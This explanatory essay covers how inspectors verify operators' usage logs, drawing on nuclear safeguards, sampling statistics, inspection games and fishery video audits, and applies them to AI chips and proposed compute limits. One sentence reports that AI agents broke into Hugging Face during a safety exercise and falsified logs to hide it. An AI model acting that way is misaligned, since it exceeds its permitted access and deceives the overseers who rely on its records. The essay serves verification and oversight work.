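# Verifying operators' reports of how monitored equipment was used, from nuclear plants to AI chips

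## What inspectors are asked to check

Many laws and treaties let someone own a machine but restrict what they do with it. A state may run centrifuges as long as they enrich uranium for power stations. A buyer may import a powerful computer as long as it is not used for weapons work. Inspectors are seldom present while the machine runs, so verification means judging afterwards, from records, how it was used. Most of those records come from the party that the rule binds.

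In a simple case, a company holds a permit to run a machine for civilian research. At the end of the quarter, it gives an inspector a log with the line "machine 4, 1,140 hours, permitted work". The inspector did not see the machine run, and it is now switched off. She can check the log only against the machine itself and any other evidence she can find, such as an electricity bill, the goods the machine produced, or an account from someone who worked the night shift. The company is the *operator*, the party that runs the equipment and reports its use. Its dated record is a *usage log*, and the formal statement it makes based on that log is its *declaration*.

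In that line, the operator claims that the machine used was number 4, that it ran for 1,140 hours, and that the work was of the permitted kind. An hour counter might be enough to check the running time, but hardly anything an inspector can attach to the outside of a machine will show what the work was for.

The machine in this example is *monitored equipment*, meaning equipment whose use the rule restricts, such as a centrifuge or an AI chip. A *recording device* only observes that use, as a camera, a power meter or a tap on a network cable does. The two are easy to confuse because both produce records of use. For example, the machine's control system counts running hours, and so does a meter on its power cable. The meter's count can be wrong too. Whoever installed the meter or holds the key to its cabinet could have tampered with it, and it can drift, lose power or be attached to the wrong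 cable. The inspector therefore has to check both records, and also whether the meter was working and untouched the whole time.

Even a monitoring device that works perfectly can verify only what it senses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes power meters and communication monitors that could detect tampering and provide remote proof that their readings are genuine. These devices would show how much energy AI chips used and how the chips exchanged data over time, but not what the chips were computing. In the example, inspectors could use them to check the "1,140 hours" but not whether those hours were spent on "permitted work".

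### Correct and complete

A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it includes everything the operator should have declared.

The pair comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, former agency staff recall how they arrived at it in the early 1990s, when checking that declared things were as declared no longer seemed enough. Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it declared, and North Korea was the agency's first case for investigating completeness. Then South Africa presented a stock of enriched uranium, and the agency had to judge whether that was all the country's plants had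 ever made. It could do so only because the plants had kept fifteen years of records.

The wording took an extensive discussion in the offices of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general. The staff debated whether correctness already implied completeness. One can see why it might: if a state declares that a list is its whole inventory, a missing item makes that statement false, and completeness is just correctness about the word "whole". They decided to keep the two apart. Correctness meant that if a state said it had something, it did. Completeness meant that the state had diverted none of its declared material and had no undeclared material or activities. (That is a little wider than the everyday sense of the word, since it takes in the misuse of things the state did declare.)

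Separating correctness from completeness is useful in practice because testing each takes different work. To test correctness, an inspector picks a line in the declaration, finds the machine it describes, and takes a measurement. To test completeness, she starts with a machine she comes across and looks for its line in the declaration. Nobody can give her a list of undeclared machines to look for, and if she finds none, she may only have looked in the wrong places.

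A declaration can be correct but incomplete. Suppose an operator has ten machines and truthfully logs nine of them. An inspector who checks the entries against other evidence will find them accurate, however many she checks. She could discover the tenth machine only from evidence outside the log, such as an invoice or a power draw too large for nine machines.

Suppose the log covers all ten machines and every hour of the quarter, with totals that add up. On several nights machine 4 did forbidden work, which the operator entered as "calibration". The log looks complete but is incorrect. Strictly, it is also incomplete, because the operator should have declared the forbidden run. The two faults overlap more than their definitions suggest, since operators often make a false entry to avoid leaving a gap in the log.

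An operator could also, in good faith, give an inspector a log that its own software had falsified. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026) cites a Reuters report on nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Last, suppose an honest operator has a meter that runs 5% slow, and so declares 1,140 hours for machine 4 when it really ran for 1,200. The declaration is incorrect even though nobody lied, because neither correctness nor completeness depends on intent. An inspector can't tell from the declaration whether the missing sixty hours were lost to a slow meter or hidden, so a mismatch can only be the start of an inquiry. The IAEA follows this approach. According to its *Verification and other safeguards activities*, it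 evaluates each activity afterward, identifies the inconsistencies and anomalies that need following up, and may include the follow-up in its next plan.

### Records, reports and the material itself

Nuclear safeguards are the oldest large system of this kind and the model for much that came later. Their main legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Five parties to it count as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets out. This duty has always covered material a state didn't declare, so leaving something out was a breach from the beginning. Inspectors began looking harder for omissions in the 1990s.

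A nuclear plant keeps operating and accounting records, which cover how it ran and what material it received, held and shipped. The state sends accounting reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An inspector visits the plant, compares its records with the state's reports, and checks that the material is actually there. The IAEA likens this to a bank audit.

If the plant's records and the state's reports disagree, someone made a copying error or changed the figures before they reached the IAEA. If the two agree but the material is not in the store, the cause may be a loss, a bad measurement or a theft, and the inspector has to find out which. If the records, reports and material all agree, the declaration is correct as far as the inspector has checked, but these comparisons would not detect uranium that was never recorded.

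For the physical check, inspectors count and weigh items and use radiation detectors, which can identify material without altering it. They also send small samples to the agency's laboratories for a much more accurate analysis that destroys the sample.

Inspectors also look beyond the accounting records. They compare a plant's layout with the design the state submitted, to confirm that the design information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the facility. They collect environmental samples, because traces of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium can reveal undeclared work. Between visits, the agency relies on seals, cameras and detectors, including almost 300 unattended systems, some of which transmit data to Vienna. These are all recording devices or aids to them, and they have the weaknesses already described.

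Nuclear inspectors have one great advantage over someone checking a usage log, which is that they can weigh the uranium if they doubt the records. Nobody can go back and observe an hour of machine time. Enrichment is an intermediate case, because inspectors can't observe a centrifuge's past hours but can weigh the uranium it enriched. When a machine leaves no product to weigh, inspectors need substitute evidence, and much of the difficulty with AI chips depends on how good that evidence is.

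### Why anyone would check an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple calculations in parallel. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often many thousands of them, with their power and cooling. *Training* is the computing that produces an AI model. In its first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous collection of it. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. *Inference* is running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so inspectors can tell little about which work the chips are doing just by seeing them. A government might want to restrict training in particular because larger training runs have produced models with abilities their developers did not foresee, such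 as hacking, or because it fears a race with a rival.

Chips are easier to check than models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that current methods for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to verify the model reliably to another party. Inspectors can count computing hardware because it is physical. The most advanced AI systems need a great deal of it, and the computing used to train them has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, which limits where undeclared chips could come from.

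The board also describes a reporting scheme much like the nuclear one. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company that supplies the computing would verify the notice before granting access. The inspector could then compare the developer's records with the supplier's. This helps much less when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer and the supplier are then the same company. Developers can also rent capacity in a different jurisdiction, a gap the board points out. An accurate log of the chips at home would not reveal this use.

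### The politics in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but have been slow to discuss limits on it. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a failed meeting in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security advisor at the time of the meeting, told the paper that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Later that year, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic, a US AI developer, revealed Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability.

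At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text limits anyone's computing, so inspectors have nothing to check under the agreement.

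Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. As in nuclear safeguards, companies would report to their state and the state would report abroad, but so far the arrangement includes no inspectors.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers commit to common limits on their models and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage it has never seen and records the probability *p* that it gives to each token (a word or piece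 of a word) that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the passage, so a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would change as safety techniques improve.

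All of this rests on figures that developers measure themselves. OpenAI computed its numbers on its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news site TechCrunch. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki did not specify who would verify the milestone either. Microsoft also measured its own model, MAI-2 Base, but used OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. It reported 0.819, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because both companies split text into tokens the same way. Even correct figures for every declared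 model would not show whether a developer has an undeclared one.

A developer could also cheat while making a declaration that is correct and complete. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on 4 December by publishing his own company's curve and describing three drawbacks of log-perplexity, also called loss, as a basis for limits. The details here come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay. One drawback is that a developer could adjust its training so that the figure gets worse while the model stays just as strong, and so stay under a limit while giving up almost nothing. The measure also misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Finally, Kaplan fears that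 a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants binding law instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), he would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, modelled on bank supervision, and he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Inspectors would then examine models more than chips. But regulators who could block a training run would still need to know which runs were under way.

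Both companies have already made the kind of statement an inspector would have to check. OpenAI reports that it suspended training of its most capable models to work on safety, and complains that it made such choices without knowing whether its rivals hold to comparable standards. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. To confirm Anthropic's delay, an outsider would need to establish that the company's chips were used for something other than pretraining during those weeks, and that the company wasn't pretraining the model on other chips, rented or abroad.

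## Random sampling: how many records to check

An inspector rarely has time to check all of a thousand log entries, so she checks a random sample carefully. The sample size depends on how many false entries she wants to be able to catch and what chance of missing them all she can accept.

Suppose that a share *p* of the entries is false. One random draw turns up a true entry with probability 1 − *p*. If she makes *k* independent draws, putting each entry back before the next, the chance that they are all true is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. Her chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore

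1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of the entries are false, ten draws give her a 40% chance and 59 draws give her just over 95%.

In practice she has no reason to check the same entry twice. For a finite stock checked without repeats, the IAEA uses an approximation:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here *N* is the number of items in the stock, *d* is the number of false ones, and β is the risk the inspector will accept of missing every false one. The number of items to check is *n*, rounded up.

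An inspector who checks *n* of *N* items misses any given false item with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If the misses were independent, the inspector would miss all *d* false items with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula. The misses are not quite independent, because when the inspector misses one false item, all *n* checks fall on the other *N* − 1 items, which makes each of those slightly more likely to be checked. The true chance of missing all *d* false items is therefore a little lower than β, and the formula gives slightly more checks than necessary.

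If 50 of 1,000 items record misuse and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of missing all 50, then *n* is about 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/50)) = 58.2, which rounds up to 59 checks. (An exact calculation gives 57.) If only one item records misuse, *n* rises to 950, because a 95% chance of picking that item requires checking 95% of the stock.

| Misused items among 1,000 | Checks for 20% detection | 50% | 90% | 95% |
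|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 14 | 46 | 59 |
| 10 | 23 | 67 | 206 | 259 |
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 | 950 |

The IAEA commonly works at 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls the low, medium and high verification levels.

The number of random checks an inspector needs depends much more on the share of items that are false than on the total number of items. If 5% of a million log entries are false, about 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 50 of the million are false, the same chance requires about 58,000 checks. Misuse of a fixed size therefore takes many more checks to find in a larger log.

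The inspector has to decide how much misuse matters before she can calculate the sample size. The IAEA starts from the smallest loss of material it wants to be sure of detecting and divides by the average amount in each item to get *d*. Someone checking AI chips could do the same with chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). If a forbidden job would need at least 500 chip-hours and each log entry covers ten, then *d* is 50. If a job of ten chip-hours would be a serious breach, *d* is one, and she might as well read the whole log.

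If 50 entries had been false, checking a sample of 59 would have caught at least one of them about 95 times in 100. This does not mean that a clean sample makes the operator 95% likely to be honest. That probability also depends on how likely cheating was to begin with, which the formula does not include.

The inspector also has to choose the records at random. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes random sampling from systematic sampling, such as taking every fifth item, and an operator who knows the interval can hide misuse in the items the inspector will skip. The operator must also finalize his records before he learns which ones the inspector will check. A sample of the log won't include any machine the operator never logged.

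### When a check may miss the fault

The discussion so far assumes that checking a false item always exposes it. The IAEA's formula makes the same assumption by treating measurement error as negligible. Real checks sometimes miss false items, and an operator can exploit this.

Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 2 kg of nuclear material, and the loss of 100 kg would matter. A thief could empty 50 containers. This is a *gross defect*, where all or most of the declared material is missing from an item, and 59 random checks would probably find one. He could instead take half the contents of 100 containers, which is a *partial defect*. Because twice as many containers are now false, 30 checks would probably include one. Or he could take 5% from every container, which is a *bias defect*. The inspector then needs to open only one container, but she has to detect that 100 g of its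 2 kg is missing.

Spreading the theft over more items makes a random sample more likely to include an affected one, but the smaller loss from each is harder to detect. Inspectors therefore need a different method for each kind of defect. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counting items and checking simple attributes, such as whether a container gives off the right kind of radiation, is enough for gross defects. Partial defects require weighing and neutron or gamma-ray detectors, which measure the material to within 1–10%. Bias defects require laboratory analysis, which is typically accurate to 0.1–1%. With an error of 10%, a gamma-ray measurement could easily fail to reveal the missing 100 g.

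Laboratory work is slow and costly, so the IAEA divides a sample among two or three methods, giving many containers a quick test and only a few the full analysis. This works because a thief who takes only a little from each container must take from many to steal a significant amount, so even a small sample is likely to include one of them.

A usage log can have similar faults. An entry might report a night of permitted work when the machine spent all of the night, half of it, or a few minutes of every hour on forbidden work. An inspector might catch the first case by glancing at the machine's output. The inspector would need much more to catch the last: a measurement of computing accurate to a few percent and a reliable estimate of how much the permitted work should have taken.

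The glossary distinguishes two probabilities that the simple formula treats as one. *Selection probability* is the chance that the sample includes at least one defective item. *Identification probability* is the chance that checking a defective item reveals the defect. The *detection probability* combines the two and can be well below the inspector's target.

Call the chance of recognition *r*. A false item now gives itself away only if the inspector selects it and also recognises it, which happens with probability *r* × *n*/*N*. The same reasoning as before gives

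n = N(1 − β^(1/d)) / r

In the example with 50 misused items among 1,000, suppose the inspector recognises misuse only half the time. She now needs 117 checks for a 95% chance of detecting at least one misused item, and 59 checks would give her only a 78% chance. If she recognises misuse one time in ten, she needs 582 checks, and 59 would give her a 26% chance. If she recognises it one time in twenty, even checking all 1,000 items would not reach 95%, because she would miss all 50 about 8% of the time. If only one item is misused and she recognises misuse half the time, she has a 50% chance of missing it even if she checks everything.

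These figures are probably optimistic because they assume that each failure to recognise misuse is independent of the others. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which average out over repeated measurements, from systematic errors, which stay the same every time. A good disguise works like a systematic error. If an operator records forbidden training as "calibration" and the inspector's evidence can't distinguish the two, *r* is zero for all of those false entries, and no number of checks will help. For AI chips, better evidence per check is therefore more useful than a larger sample.

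Recognition can also depend on timing, since traces of misuse may fade or an operator may clean them up. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, a paper on scheduling nuclear inspections, includes how long these traces last in its calculation of detection probability. In a rough version of this calculation, an inspector who visits on twelve randomly chosen days in a year has about a 64% chance of arriving in time if the traces last thirty days, but only about 3% if they last one day.

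Checks can also flag true entries as false. If each check had a 1% chance of doing this, a sample of 59 would produce at least one false alarm for an honest operator about 45% of the time. The IAEA generally sets its tests so that the chance of a false alarm is small, for example 1%, and follows up a flagged defect with a further sample. However, making false alarms less likely usually lowers *r*, so the inspector needs to make more checks.

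### Operators who watch the inspector

An operator can watch which dates an inspector chooses for visits and adapt, but by the time she samples a finished log, he has already acted. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. The subject grew out of arms control problems in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

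*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the operator can count the visits as they happen. In the smallest case, the inspector has one visit to cover two weeks. If she always visits in the same week, the operator cheats in the other, so she has to choose the week at random.

Suppose the operator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches him, and let *q* be the chance that she visits in the first week. His expected gain from cheating in the first week is (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*. If he waits, he can cheat safely in the second week only if she has already used her visit, so his expected gain is *q*. She does best by making the two equal, which gives *q* = 1/3. She is more likely to save her only visit for the second week because using it in the first would let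 him cheat safely in the second.

In equilibrium the operator also randomises, and he cheats with probability 5/9 over the two weeks. The inspector can improve on this by publicly committing to the same odds of visiting, without revealing the date. Von Stengel shows that the operator then acts legally as long as she has visits left. In the two-week case he cheats only if she came in the first week, so the probability of cheating falls to 1/3. The result also suggests that an inspector should not let anyone know that she has made her last visit.

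Under the paper's assumptions, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations she has already missed, so she can use it even though she has no way of knowing that number.

Cryptographers have come to think about cheats in a similar way. They design protocols that let two parties who distrust each other compute something together without revealing their private data. Earlier protocols mostly assumed either a party that follows the rules but tries to learn the other's data, or one that will do anything, and protection against the latter was often too slow to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an intermediate case, the *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Their protocols guarantee that the honest party detects an attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, the deterrence factor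 ε.

One of the methods is a form of random sampling. One party prepares ten scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens nine at random, checks them, and runs the tenth. A single rigged copy escapes notice only if it is the one left unopened. Together with a second safeguard, this gives an ε of about 0.9. With three copies and a weaker second safeguard, ε is 0.5 and the protocol runs much faster.

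How large ε needs to be depends on the stakes. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, give the condition. Let *H* be what a party gets by behaving honestly, *C* what it gets by cheating successfully, and *F* what it gets if the other side catches it. Honesty pays better on average when

ε > (C − H) / (C − F)

The condition for deterrence rearranges to ε × (*C* − *F*) > *C* − *H*. The chance of detection times the penalty must be greater than the gain from cheating, where the penalty includes the gain that the cheat forfeits. If honesty is worth 0, successful cheating 1, and getting caught −4, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter. In the table above, five checks out of 1,000 give about that chance when there are 50 misused items, whereas an inspector who wants 95% confidence needs 59.

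This is the strongest argument for light sampling, but it depends entirely on the penalty. If the penalty is no larger than what the operator stood to gain, the chance of detection has to be above 50% to deter him. No sample will deter him if there is no penalty at all. Aumann and Lindell expect such a party to weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit, not to avoid exposure in every case. A government that believed a secret AI project would decide a war might consider the benefit very large.

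False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest operators can be penalized too. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) derive the condition for deterrence when an inspector announces her test procedure in advance, a practice they say various international safeguards systems follow. The operator behaves legally if his expected loss from cheating, minus his expected gain, exceeds his expected loss from a false accusation. With the same stakes as before, and a 10% chance that an honest operator suffers a false alarm and loses 2, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 20% to 24%.

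### Will anyone impose the penalty?

A threatened penalty may not be credible. Asharov and Orlandi raise one version of this objection against the original covert model. If Bob catches Alice cheating, he can't prove it to anyone else, because he could have forged the whole exchange himself. If Alice is a powerful company and Bob is an ordinary citizen, she has little to fear when only he knows that she cheated. An inspector who accuses a large state could be in much the same position.

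They respond by changing the protocol so that when Bob detects cheating, he also gets a certificate that any third party can check. Nobody can forge a certificate against an honest party, and publishing one reveals nothing about Bob's private data. Public exposure hurts a cheater more than exposure to one person, so a smaller ε is enough, which makes the protocol more efficient.

Even if Alice signs all her messages, she can break off contact when she sees that Bob has chosen to check an item she knows is bad, leaving him with a suspicion but no proof. The protocol therefore requires her to hand over signed answers to every possible challenge before she learns which one Bob has picked, in a form that lets him open only the answer to that challenge. An operator of monitored machines can use the same trick by reporting that the one file an inspector asked for is corrupt.

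The certificate provides proof, but somebody still has to act on it. Game theorists can exclude empty threats from their models. Avenhaus and Okada, for example, use subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats a player would not want to carry out when the time came. But their model takes the operator's loss on detection as given. If other governments would rather keep trading with the violator than punish it, that loss is small, and the model does not include a remedy. A more practical answer is to make the penalty modest, automatic and payable by the operator, so that nobody has to decide to impose it. A fishery in Canada works this way.

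### Fishing logs and video

In March 2006 British Columbia began monitoring every trip by its hook-and-line and trap boats that catch groundfish, the species living near the seabed. *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) describes the system and its first three years. Each boat has quotas for about twenty species, and the skipper logs the number of fish of each species in every haul, including any thrown back. The quotas give skippers a reason to leave some fish out, so cameras record the side of the boat whenever the crew sets or hauls gear, and satellite positioning linked to the winches shows where the boat fished. Paid validators count and weigh the fish on the dock.

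Within two weeks of unloading, reviewers watch the video of a random 10% of each trip's hauls and compare their counts with the log. They check one haul for a trip of up to 14 hauls, two for a trip of 15 to 24, and so on. If the counts agree within a set tolerance, the log becomes the official record of the catch. According to Stanley and colleagues, an undercount of 5% would pass. If the log fails, reviewers may review the whole trip's video at the vessel's expense, and the skipper may also have to take and pay for a human observer on the next trip. Fisheries and Oceans Canada also warns skippers in *The commercial groundfish integration program* that they may have to pay for a full review.

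The sample is small compared with the sizes the formulas give. The average trip had about twenty hauls, and reviewers watched two of them. A skipper who misreported one haul per trip would run about a 10% risk of being caught on each trip, and about 47% over six trips, roughly a boat's total for a year. To deter a skipper who considers only one trip, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. Stanley and colleagues compare the audit to a police speed trap, which discourages speeding without measuring every car.

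The logs nonetheless seem to have been accurate. The test case was yelloweye rockfish, whose uncertain numbers had helped prompt the reform. In the 2008–09 season, reviewers watched 2,968 hauls and counted 8,101 yelloweye; the logs for those hauls recorded 8,099. The skippers did not know which hauls the reviewers would choose, so the agreement is some evidence that the logs for unwatched hauls were accurate too.

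The difference of two fish makes the logs look slightly more accurate than they were, because errors in different places cancelled out. The logs had 44 fewer fish than the video on the outer coast and 42 more in the inside waters, which is 17% too many for that small area. Multiplying the reviewers' average count per haul by the number of hauls gives an independent estimate of the total catch. This estimate was about 71,700 fish, close to the 72,400 in the logs, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 52,400 to 94,400. The haul-by-haul comparison is much stronger evidence, because this estimate alone could not rule out that skippers had left out a fifth of their catch.

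Both analyses come from people close to the programme. Stanley works for the fisheries department, and McElderry for Archipelago Marine Research, which runs the electronic monitoring. The detailed figures are from a companion article, *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009). A later study, *Validation of Hook-and-Line Catch Estimates*, covers four other species, including lingcod and spiny dogfish. It identifies non-random sampling as a weakness of the programme, but finds evidence that the reviewed hauls are representative and that the catch figures are good in most cases.

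Video that nobody can review could make the sample less random, because a skipper who can choose which hauls are filmed through a dirty lens has some control over which hauls are checked. In 2008–09, 6% of trips got no review, and 9% fell short of the 10% target, down from 15% in the first year. The causes included equipment failure, skippers not switching the equipment on, and slime on the lens. Reviewers noticed no suspicious pattern, but at first they did not record why they had to skip a haul, so nobody could test this properly.

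Skippers also had a known way to cheat within the rules. A skipper could leave 5% of his fish out of the log and dump another 5% before reaching the dock, and each discrepancy would be small enough to pass. If every skipper did this, the real catch would exceed the reported catch by 10% or more. The fishers who helped design the audit thought this unlikely. They said that counting accurately was hard enough already, and that nobody would deliberately use up his margin for honest mistakes when a failed audit meant paying for a full review. The agreement on yelloweye fits their prediction.

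The programme reviews only a sample of the video because of cost. Archipelago Marine Research (2011) put the cost of audit-based monitoring at about 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. Reviewing all the video would add about 150% to that cost, and using observers on the boats instead would add about 300%. Many of these boats have a crew of one or two. The industry, which pays about three quarters of the bill, has asked whether reviewers could watch 5% of hauls instead of 10%, or be less strict with skippers who have a clean history. Stanley and colleagues think managers could try this safely. Random review would still give an unbiased, though less precise, estimate of the total catch, so managers would notice if the logs became less accurate.

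The designers also changed the fishing rules where video was unreliable. Reviewers can't reliably tell some rockfish species apart on video (a low *r*, in the terms used above), so the programme requires crews to keep every rockfish they catch for validators to identify on the dock. Most of these fish would die even if crews released them.

Video of the hauling can't show a skipper throwing fish overboard on the way home after honestly logging them as kept, however many hauls reviewers watch. To catch this, validators compare the number of fish logged as kept with the number that arrive at the dock. They count the fish one by one, at some cost and annoyance to the skippers, because the average weight of a yelloweye varies too widely from trip to trip for weight alone to be enough. New Zealand's fisheries ministry has taken an interest in the same comparison. *Using Electronic Monitoring to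 Document Snapper Discards and Validate Catch effort Data* (Pria, Pierre and colleagues, 2016), a report on the country's snapper fishery, includes an appendix on discards of fish that crews had first kept, using British Columbia as the example.

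## Reconciling logs with stocks and flows

The dock count in British Columbia works because a fish that a skipper logs as kept has to turn up on the dock. Most equipment leaves similar traces. A machine takes in electricity and raw material and produces heat, waste and usually a product, so a false entry in its usage log will disagree with some other record unless the operator falsifies that record too. Inspectors *reconcile* a log when they compare it with what went in and what came out.

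If machine 4 draws 2 kilowatts, it should have used 2,280 kilowatt-hours in the 1,140 hours the company declared. If the machine's own meter reads 3,000, the machine may have run for another 360 hours, or someone may have plugged a heater into the same circuit. To hide the extra hours, the company would have to tamper with the meter, which is much easier if it owns the meter.

The more records can be checked against each other, the harder it is to falsify them consistently. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel between 1971 and 1990, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The charts were the operator's own, and nobody had authenticated them. But Ehinger and Johnson (2009) point out in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that falsifying many charts consistently would have taken the operator great effort,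 and that inspectors used the charts several times to resolve discrepancies.

### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors do this comparison as a sum. The operator measures everything that enters or leaves a defined part of the plant, and at intervals, usually once a year, measures everything inside it. For the period between two stocktakings,

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

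MUF stands for *material unaccounted for*. The first three terms give the amount that should be in the plant according to the books, and the last is the amount the operator found there. A positive MUF means that something seems to be missing, and a negative one that the plant seems to have gained material. (South Africa's declaration of enriched uranium was a case for a balance of this kind, stretched over fifteen years.)

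Where the material stays in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be exactly zero, and the IAEA investigates anything else as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Plants that handle powders and liquids hardly ever get zero. Their instruments are slightly off, and some of the material sticks to the inside of the equipment. The inspector therefore has to ask whether MUF is larger than ordinary errors would explain, which she can do only if she knows the standard error of each term. If the four errors are independent, their squares add:

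σ(MUF) = √(σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing))

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and finds 114 kg at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. If the standard error is 1 kg for each stocktaking and 3 kg each for receipts and shipments, the standard error of MUF is √(1 + 9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.5 kg. The usual test is whether MUF lies more than two or three standard errors from zero, which here means about 9 or 13 kg. A MUF of 6 kg passes, but a thief could still have taken 6 kg, or even 10 kg if measurement errors hid 4 kg of the loss.

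Measuring more often reduces the effect of random errors but not of a consistent bias. Suppose the 1,000 kg arrives in 100 batches of 10 kg and each weighing has an error of 1%. Random errors would largely cancel, leaving the total off by about 1 kg. If the scale reads 1% high every time, the total is off by 10 kg. Weighing the shipments on the same scale would cancel most of this bias, but a plant that receives spent fuel and ships plutonium powder has to measure the two in different ways.

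One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so an operator who overstates it to hide a theft starts the next year with the missing material still on the books. He has to repeat the overstatement at every later stocktaking, or the loss will show up in the balance.

For each type of plant, the IAEA publishes the error it expects, as a share of the material, when the operator closes the balance. The figures date from the 1970s and range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for waste stores, with 1% for extracting plutonium from spent fuel and 4% for scrap stores.

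### Checking the operator's measurements

Every number in the sum comes from the operator. If he takes 8 kg from the store and records the closing stock as though the material were still there, MUF will not change. The inspector therefore measures a random sample of the items herself and subtracts her result for each from the declared value to get the *operator–inspector difference*.

If the operator and the inspector make only random errors, the differences between the declared values and her measurements scatter around zero. If the declared values are consistently higher, the operator's instruments read high, the inspector's read low, or material is missing. She scales up the average difference to the whole stock and tests the result against its standard error, much as she tests material unaccounted for (MUF).

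In the example above, suppose her sample shows that the containers in the closing stock hold 7% less than declared, or about 106 kg instead of 114 kg. Using her figure raises MUF from 6 kg to 14 kg, more than three of the operator's standard errors. Her sampling adds some error, so the evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. She still can't tell whether the cause is theft or a badly calibrated scale, but she now has grounds to demand an explanation.

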